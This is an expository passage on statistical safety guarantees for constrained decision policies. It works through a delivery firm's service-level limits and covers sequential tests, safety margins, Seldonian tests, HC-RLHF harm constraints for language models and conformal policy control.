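Test data can lose their independence in two ways. First, developers may change the policy after seeing a result and retest it on the same orders, which turns the test data into validation data. Detailed feedback makes this worse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers tests that score each submission on several criteria and report the best result so far under any weighting of them. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set must grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows even logarithmically with the number of submissions, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. This is another reason to tell developers only whether a version passed, not how it did in each region.

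The second way can occur even when the policy is frozen. If the firm checks the policy every week and raises the alarm at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a region at exactly 95% would trigger a false alarm roughly one time in six.

A sequential test allows continuous monitoring. To watch for a service level of 93%, the firm can keep a running score for each region:

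1. Start the score at 1.
2. Multiply it by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 for each late order and by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.979 for each order on time.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true late share is 5% or less, the score's expected value never rises above 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the firm checks it. If 7% of orders are late, the alarm comes after a little over 800 orders on average. At the 8.5% measured in the mountains, it comes after about 350. But at 6%, the score grows very slowly, and the alarm could take many thousands of orders. To limit the chance of any false alarm across all eight regions to 5%, the firm would raise the threshold from 20 to 160.

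This guarantee also requires orders to be independent of one another. One storm could make dozens of orders late and push the score over the threshold in an afternoon. The firm should therefore use one random order per van trip or, better, a version of the score that treats each day as one unit.

Robotics researchers use related methods because each trial with a real robot is expensive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares a new policy with a baseline, using more trials when the two are harder to tell apart. At Spotify, Schultzberg and colleagues distinguish tests for harm from tests that must confirm a product is good enough. In their simulations, they check for harm ten times as the data come in, with corrected thresholds, but run the confirming tests only on the full sample. The firm could likewise stop a trial early if a region is clearly failing, but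 wait for the planned sample before declaring a limit met.

### Regions with too few orders

The island has only 60 orders per sample. To show with 95% confidence that the true service level is at least 95%, the firm needs 59 orders with none late, 93 with one late or 124 with two late. A sample of 60 can therefore show this only if every order is on time, and if the island's true level were 96%, the chance of that would be less than 9%.

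The simplest remedy is to wait for 820 orders, which takes about 14 months at 60 orders a month. The firm should fix this period in advance, because otherwise it could stop in a month when the result happens to look good. The result will be an average over those 14 months, during which conditions may have changed.

The firm can also group the island with other ferry destinations, as long as it defines the group before seeing the results and draws conclusions only about the group as a whole.

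A test can sometimes use fewer cases if it measures more than success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests of robot policies to finer measures, which reduces the number of trials. The firm could record how many minutes early or late each island parcel arrives. If most arrive within a few minutes of the deadline, small delays could make many late, even if few in the sample were. But minutes do not directly measure the share of late orders, and converting them into that share requires a model that adds assumptions the firm can hardly test with 60 orders. Until the firm has more orders, the verdict for the island remains undetermined.

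## Safety margins and tests a policy must pass before release

A cost-minimising policy ends up so close to its limit that even 2,000 test orders per region are often too few to tell whether it meets that limit. The firm can change this by training the policy to keep a margin from its limit, and by releasing it only if it passes a test on data not used to develop it.

### How large a margin has to be

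A margin is extra slack that the firm deliberately demands during training or selection. The simplest rule applies the same margin to every policy. It must then cover the largest error the sample might contain for any policy the optimiser could choose. Xue and colleagues point out that such a margin is probably stricter than necessary for policies whose results vary little, and that the formulas for it typically depend on quantities nobody knows. The alternative is a margin proportional to each policy's own standard error:

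$$\hat G(\theta) + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt{n}} \le 0.$$

Here σ̂(θ) is the standard deviation of individual orders' contributions to the constraint, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for 95%).

Without a margin, the true constraint values of fitted policies vary around zero, so about half of them break the limit. The margin moves the centre of this distribution z standard errors below zero without changing its width. With z = 1.645, 95% of the policies meet the limit.

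With 400 orders and a service level near 95%, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points. To have a 95% probability of meeting the limit in one region, the firm needs a margin of 1.8 points, so it has to train for a service level of 96.8%. With this margin in eight independent regions with binding limits, it would meet all eight only 66% of the time. A joint probability of 95% requires a 99.4% probability in each region, which takes a margin of 2.49 standard errors, or 2.7 points. If the firm doesn't want to assume independence, it can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among the regions. This takes only slightly more, 2.50 standard errors, and is valid for any correlation.

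The table shows the margin and the cost per order for one region, using the earlier cost formula. The firm needs the last row for all eight regions.

| Chance of meeting the region's true limit | Margin with 400 orders | Cost per order | Margin with 1,600 orders | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | £4.40 | 0 | £4.40 |
| 75% | 0.7 points | £4.47 | 0.4 points | £4.43 |
| 90% | 1.4 points | £4.56 | 0.7 points | £4.46 |
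| 95% | 1.8 points | £4.62 | 0.9 points | £4.49 |
| 99.4% | 2.7 points | £4.87 | 1.4 points | £4.55 |

Xue and colleagues add a margin only to the limits that bind in a first run without margins, because regions with real slack don't need one. If three of the eight limits bind, the margin for joint 95% confidence drops from 2.7 to 2.3 points.

### Building the margin into training

The formula above is awkward to optimise, because adding the standard error usually makes a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues replace it with a form of distributionally robust optimisation:

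$$\sup_{P:\;D(P\,\|\,\hat P)\,\le\, z^2/n}\; \mathbb{E}_P[g(\theta;Z)] \le 0.$$

The sample P̂ gives every recorded order the same weight. P is any other set of weights close to it, and the policy has to meet the limit under the worst of them. The distance D is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in the weights.

Suppose 13 of a region's 400 orders are late. At 95% confidence, the worst permitted weights count each late order as about 1.45 orders and each on-time order as slightly less than one. This raises the late share from 3.25% to 4.7%, so the policy meets the 5% limit. With 14 late orders, the reweighted share is 5.01% and the policy narrowly fails. The reweighted value is very close to the measured value plus z standard errors, so the two constraints require nearly the same slack.

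The robust version fits into the earlier primal-dual loop. The first step fits two extra numbers along with the policy, and the loop adjusts the penalty using the reweighted constraint value instead of the measured one. The user only has to look up z if there is a single limit, but with several limits must also estimate how strongly the errors correlate or divide the risk equally, as above.

On the Adult income data, Xue and colleagues aimed for a 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% chance of meeting the limit on the difference between men and women. Over 100 repetitions, the classifiers met the limit at these target rates. Aiming for 95% raised the classifier's error rate by about two percentage points compared with training without a margin.

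That classifier was a logistic regression with few parameters relative to the amount of data. A flexible policy can use up the margin by overfitting. In the earlier example with 40 districts and ten orders in each, an optimiser without a margin bought about eight fast vans and reached a true service level of 92%. With the 95% margin, it has to reduce the late orders in the sample to 13, which takes about 13 fast vans and raises the true level to about 93%, still well below the limit. The margin is too small because it covers the sampling error of one fixed policy, and this optimiser picked the districts where the sample was most misleading.

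### Why strict limits need more data when there is little slack

A margin is useful only if some policy can meet the tightened limit. Suppose no schedule can get more than 97% of orders in one region delivered on time. The firm cannot require 97.7% there, so it needs about 740 orders instead of 400 to reduce the margin for eight regions to two percentage points.

Researchers have worked out how the available slack affects the amount of data needed in constrained decision processes, where each decision affects the next situation. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward must come within ε of the best possible, and the policy may violate the constraint by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same loss of reward but no violation. Their algorithm achieves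 strict feasibility by training to a tightened limit.

The Slater constant, ζ, is the slack of the most compliant policy available. In the region above, it is two percentage points. It matters because it limits how much reward the firm must give up to tighten the limit. Suppose the firm tightens the limit by Δ. It could gain the required slack by using the most compliant policy on a randomly chosen fraction Δ/ζ of days and the old best policy on the others. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the reward by at most Δ/ζ.

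To lose no more than ε, the firm has to keep the margin Δ below about εζ. The margin also has to cover the sampling error, so the firm must measure the constraint to within about εζ. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, the required sample size grows like 1/(ε²ζ²), compared with 1/ε² for relaxed feasibility. If the available slack ζ shrinks from three points to one, strict feasibility takes nine times as much data.

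Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, proved these rates for policies that people judge by their long-run average. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

S is the number of possible situations and A is the number of actions. B describes how long the starting situation affects the results, and H describes how long a single decision does. Wei and colleagues also constructed problems where no algorithm that samples all situations and actions equally often can beat the strict rate, so the extra factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable in the worst case.

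These results assume a simulator that the developer can start from any situation, and the upper bounds also require a condition on how much outcomes vary. When there are too many situations to list, Liu and colleagues describe each one by d features and obtain bounds that depend on d instead of S. Their strict bound also contains the factor 1/ζ². A particular firm may need far less data than the worst case, for instance if being slightly more punctual costs it little.

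### Tests that can end without a policy

Margins set during training rely on the fitted policy being close to the best one. A test on untouched data does not. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a class of algorithms that they call Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm a, which turns data D into a policy a(D), must satisfy

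$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where g is the policy's true constraint value and δ is the permitted risk, such as 5%. This is a requirement on the algorithm, and its designer has to make sure that the algorithm meets it. The user only has to define the unwanted behaviour and choose δ.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into candidate data and safety data.
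2. Use the candidate data to find the best policy under a pessimistic version of the constraint, one that predicts whether the policy will pass the next step.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on that policy's true constraint value from the safety data.
4. Return the policy if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

An unsafe policy can pass the test only if the confidence bound lies below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the candidate has millions of parameters and badly overfits the candidate data, because the safety data had no influence on the candidate.

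Suppose the firm keeps 2,000 orders from one region as safety data and sets δ at 5%. With the exact binomial bound, a policy passes if at most 83 of them are late. A policy with a true service level of exactly 95% passes less than 5% of the time, one at 96% about two thirds of the time, and one at 97% almost always. If a policy has to pass in all eight regions, one at 96% everywhere does so about once in 28 attempts. The second step needs a pessimistic constraint because a candidate without a margin would nearly always fail.

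The choice of bound also affects whether a policy passes. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, holds for any quantity with a known range, but it does not account for how little a share near 95% varies. With 400 orders it gives a margin of 6.1 points, so even a policy with no late orders would fail.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, but it does not ensure that 95% of the returned policies are safe. If a training method produces only policies that fall slightly short of the safety requirement, up to 5% of them may pass the test, and all of those will be unsafe.

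Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two problems. The first was predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

The second problem was to improve the insulin doses of a simulated person with type 1 diabetes without making dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. It could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data, but with less it mostly left the treatment unchanged.

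### High-confidence safety tests for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on the Safe RLHF method described earlier and adds a margin during training and a safety test afterwards. The training constraint is

$$\text{average harm} + K(\delta)\times\text{standard deviation of harm} \le \tau,$$

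where τ is the threshold for the average harm score. K(δ) is a weighted sum of two terms, one for the small batches used in training and one for the size of the safety dataset. The weights of 4 and 2 were found by experiment, and they make the margin wider than a single test would require. They allow for the fact that training compares many versions of the model on the same data. The safety test then uses Student's t-distribution to calculate an upper bound on the average harm score for prompts kept out of training.

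Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate by training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a permitted risk of 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test and were safe on a large held-out dataset. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so they only just support the 10% guarantee. Because the safety test never rejected a model, the experiment provides better evidence about the margin in training than about the test.

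In a second experiment they trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 samples, kept 4,000 for the safety test and tried five thresholds, once each.

| Threshold for the average harm score | Safe RLHF meets it | HC-RLHF meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

The stricter training did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two Llama models on 100 new prompts and preferred the HC-RLHF answer for helpfulness 55 times and the Safe RLHF answer 30 times. For harmlessness, it preferred the HC-RLHF answer 46 times and the Safe RLHF answer 29 times, with 25 ties, but this difference could be due to chance.

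The guarantee applies to the harm score, which another trained model produces. If that model misjudges an answer, the mistake carries over to the safety test, and more safety data would not reveal it. The score is also an average, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

### Limiting the side effects of a treatment

*Policy learning under constraint* solves a treatment problem in a similar way. Its method, PLUC, looks for the policy with the best average outcome among policies that raise the probability of a side effect by no more than a set amount, compared with treating nobody. PLUC uses records of past patients, whose doctors did not choose treatments at random, so it must first estimate the effects of treatment.

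PLUC divides the patients into three equal parts. It estimates the treatment effects on the first part and fits a policy for each combination of two settings on the second. It uses the third part to calculate a 95% upper bound on each policy's constraint value and a 95% lower bound on its benefit. It then picks the policy with the highest lower bound on benefit among those whose upper bound meets the limit. If none does, it recommends treating nobody, which always meets this limit.

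In the main simulation, treatment was allowed to raise the probability of the side effect by at most ten percentage points. The samples had 3,000, 6,000 or 18,000 patients, and the true constraint values were measured on a further million simulated patients. PLUC's policies reliably met the limit, and their benefit approached the best achievable as the samples grew. A competing method, BR-O, failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs. It sometimes produced policies with a higher benefit, but some of these broke the limit.

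The 95% confidence level applies to each candidate separately, and the simulation had 50 candidates. If all 50 were exactly at the limit and their results were independent, at least one would pass by luck 92% of the time. The candidates differ only in two settings, so their results are highly correlated and the real risk must be much lower, but it can exceed 5%. To keep the overall risk to at most 5%, a developer could divide the 5% among the candidates, which raises the margin from 1.6 to 3.1 standard errors. Or they could choose one candidate on the third part of the data and test it on a fourth.

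### Moving gradually away from a safe policy

If the firm already has a dispatcher that meets the limit, it can move towards a cheaper policy in steps and use the old dispatcher's records to decide how far to go. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this by capping how much more likely than the safe policy π₀ the new policy π may be to take any action:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

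Suppose that in some situation the old dispatcher has a 20% chance of holding a van until it is full, and the new policy has a 90% chance. With a cap β of 0.125, the combined policy has a 20% chance of holding the van, like the old dispatcher. The chance rises to 50% with β = 0.5, 80% with β = 2 and 90% with β = 4.5.

The method chooses the cap as follows:

1. Start with the smallest cap, which reproduces the safe policy.
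2. Reweight the recorded cases to estimate how often the combined policy would break the constraint.
3. Add one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight.
4. Raise the cap until the estimate exceeds the permitted risk α, and use the last cap before that.

The guarantee covers the policy that the search chooses, even though picking the best-scoring policy that looks safe would normally produce a selection effect. The chosen policy's expected violation rate is at most α plus a term that depends on how much the cap would change if one recorded case were different. The proof requires a safe policy that meets the limit, known action probabilities for both policies, and unchanged conditions. It also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

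This guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of records. If half of the policies a method produced had 4% late orders and the other half had 6%, the method would satisfy the guarantee at α = 5%, although half of its policies broke the limit. A firm whose single released policy has to meet the limit also needs a Seldonian test or a margin.

The first experiment tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers without changing the policy. It kept the share of false claims among those that remained at or below each target, and it retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods. Two further tasks tested the policy method itself. In one, a model chose which cases to learn from next, and at most 20% of its choices could break a constraint. The method kept to this limit on all three datasets, and on some of them the model's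 final predictions were more accurate than without the limit.

In the other task, which imitates problems in protein engineering, a small language model designed sequences. Without control, over 80% of its designs soon broke the rules for valid sequences. Moderate control, which permitted a rate of invalid designs above 60%, slightly improved the best design, probably because fewer trials went to invalid sequences. The limits in both tasks are much looser than the delivery firm's 5%. At 5%, the weight of the imaginary worst case would matter far more, so the firm might need many more records before it could move away from the old dispatcher at all.

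### The price of a margin

Safety margins cost money, except in the conformal experiments, where the violations were themselves wasteful. With 400 orders to train on, the delivery firm would pay 22 pence per order for a margin that gives 95% confidence in one region.

If the region places 100,000 orders a year, the margin costs about £22,000 and reduces the chance of missing the limit from 50% to 5%, so it pays for itself if a breach costs more than about £50,000 in penalties and lost customers. A firm with smaller penalties could reasonably choose a smaller margin, which costs 7 pence per order and gives a 75% chance of meeting the limit. More data also reduces the cost of the margin, but for a fixed amount of data, greater confidence still costs more.

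### Groups too small to pass

The island has only 60 orders, so a margin for 95% confidence requires all of them to be on time. At the stricter confidence level needed for eight regions, the formula requires a service level of 102%, so no policy can pass.

In the Seldonian framework, "no solution found" counts as safe. For the firm, this result would keep the old dispatcher running, which could not pass the island's test either. Refusing the new policy would deny every other region an improvement without protecting the island. The firm could instead release the new policy only in the regions that passed, provided they do not share vans with the island. It could also collect island orders for longer, or aim for more punctual service on the island than the limit requires. None of these options establishes that the island meets its limit now, so this objection remains.

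### Trying again after a failed test

When a policy fails, developers will want to improve it and test it again. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that sits exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes can reach 40%, even if every test uses new orders.

The firm can limit the total by dividing the 5% in advance, for example 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one. With 2,000 safety orders, the pass mark is then at most 80 late orders on the first attempt and 78 on the second, instead of 83 for a single attempt. The firm can also reuse the same orders under the rule described earlier, where the developers learn only that a policy failed and testing ends at the first pass. This answers most of the objection, but it requires a slightly larger margin and gives the developers much less information.

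### Guarantees under changed conditions

All of these guarantees assume that the policy will face cases like those in the data. The radius in Xue and colleagues' reweighting only has to cover sampling error, not changed conditions, so it shrinks as the sample grows. The robust linear policies described earlier use a radius meant to cover a shift, but they perform considerably worse when no shift occurs.

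A margin absorbs small shifts, but the 1.8 points that protect one region against sampling error would have been too little in the mountains, where the service level fell 3.5 points between the fresh and test samples. The firm could run the safety test on winter orders, but the guarantee would then apply only to winters like that one. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes after release and recalibrating when they occur. This limits how long a violation lasts but cannot prevent one.

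The firm would have to know how far service can fall in winter to set a margin in advance. It could estimate this from the declines in earlier winters, but records from three winters give it a sample of three, however many orders each winter contains.
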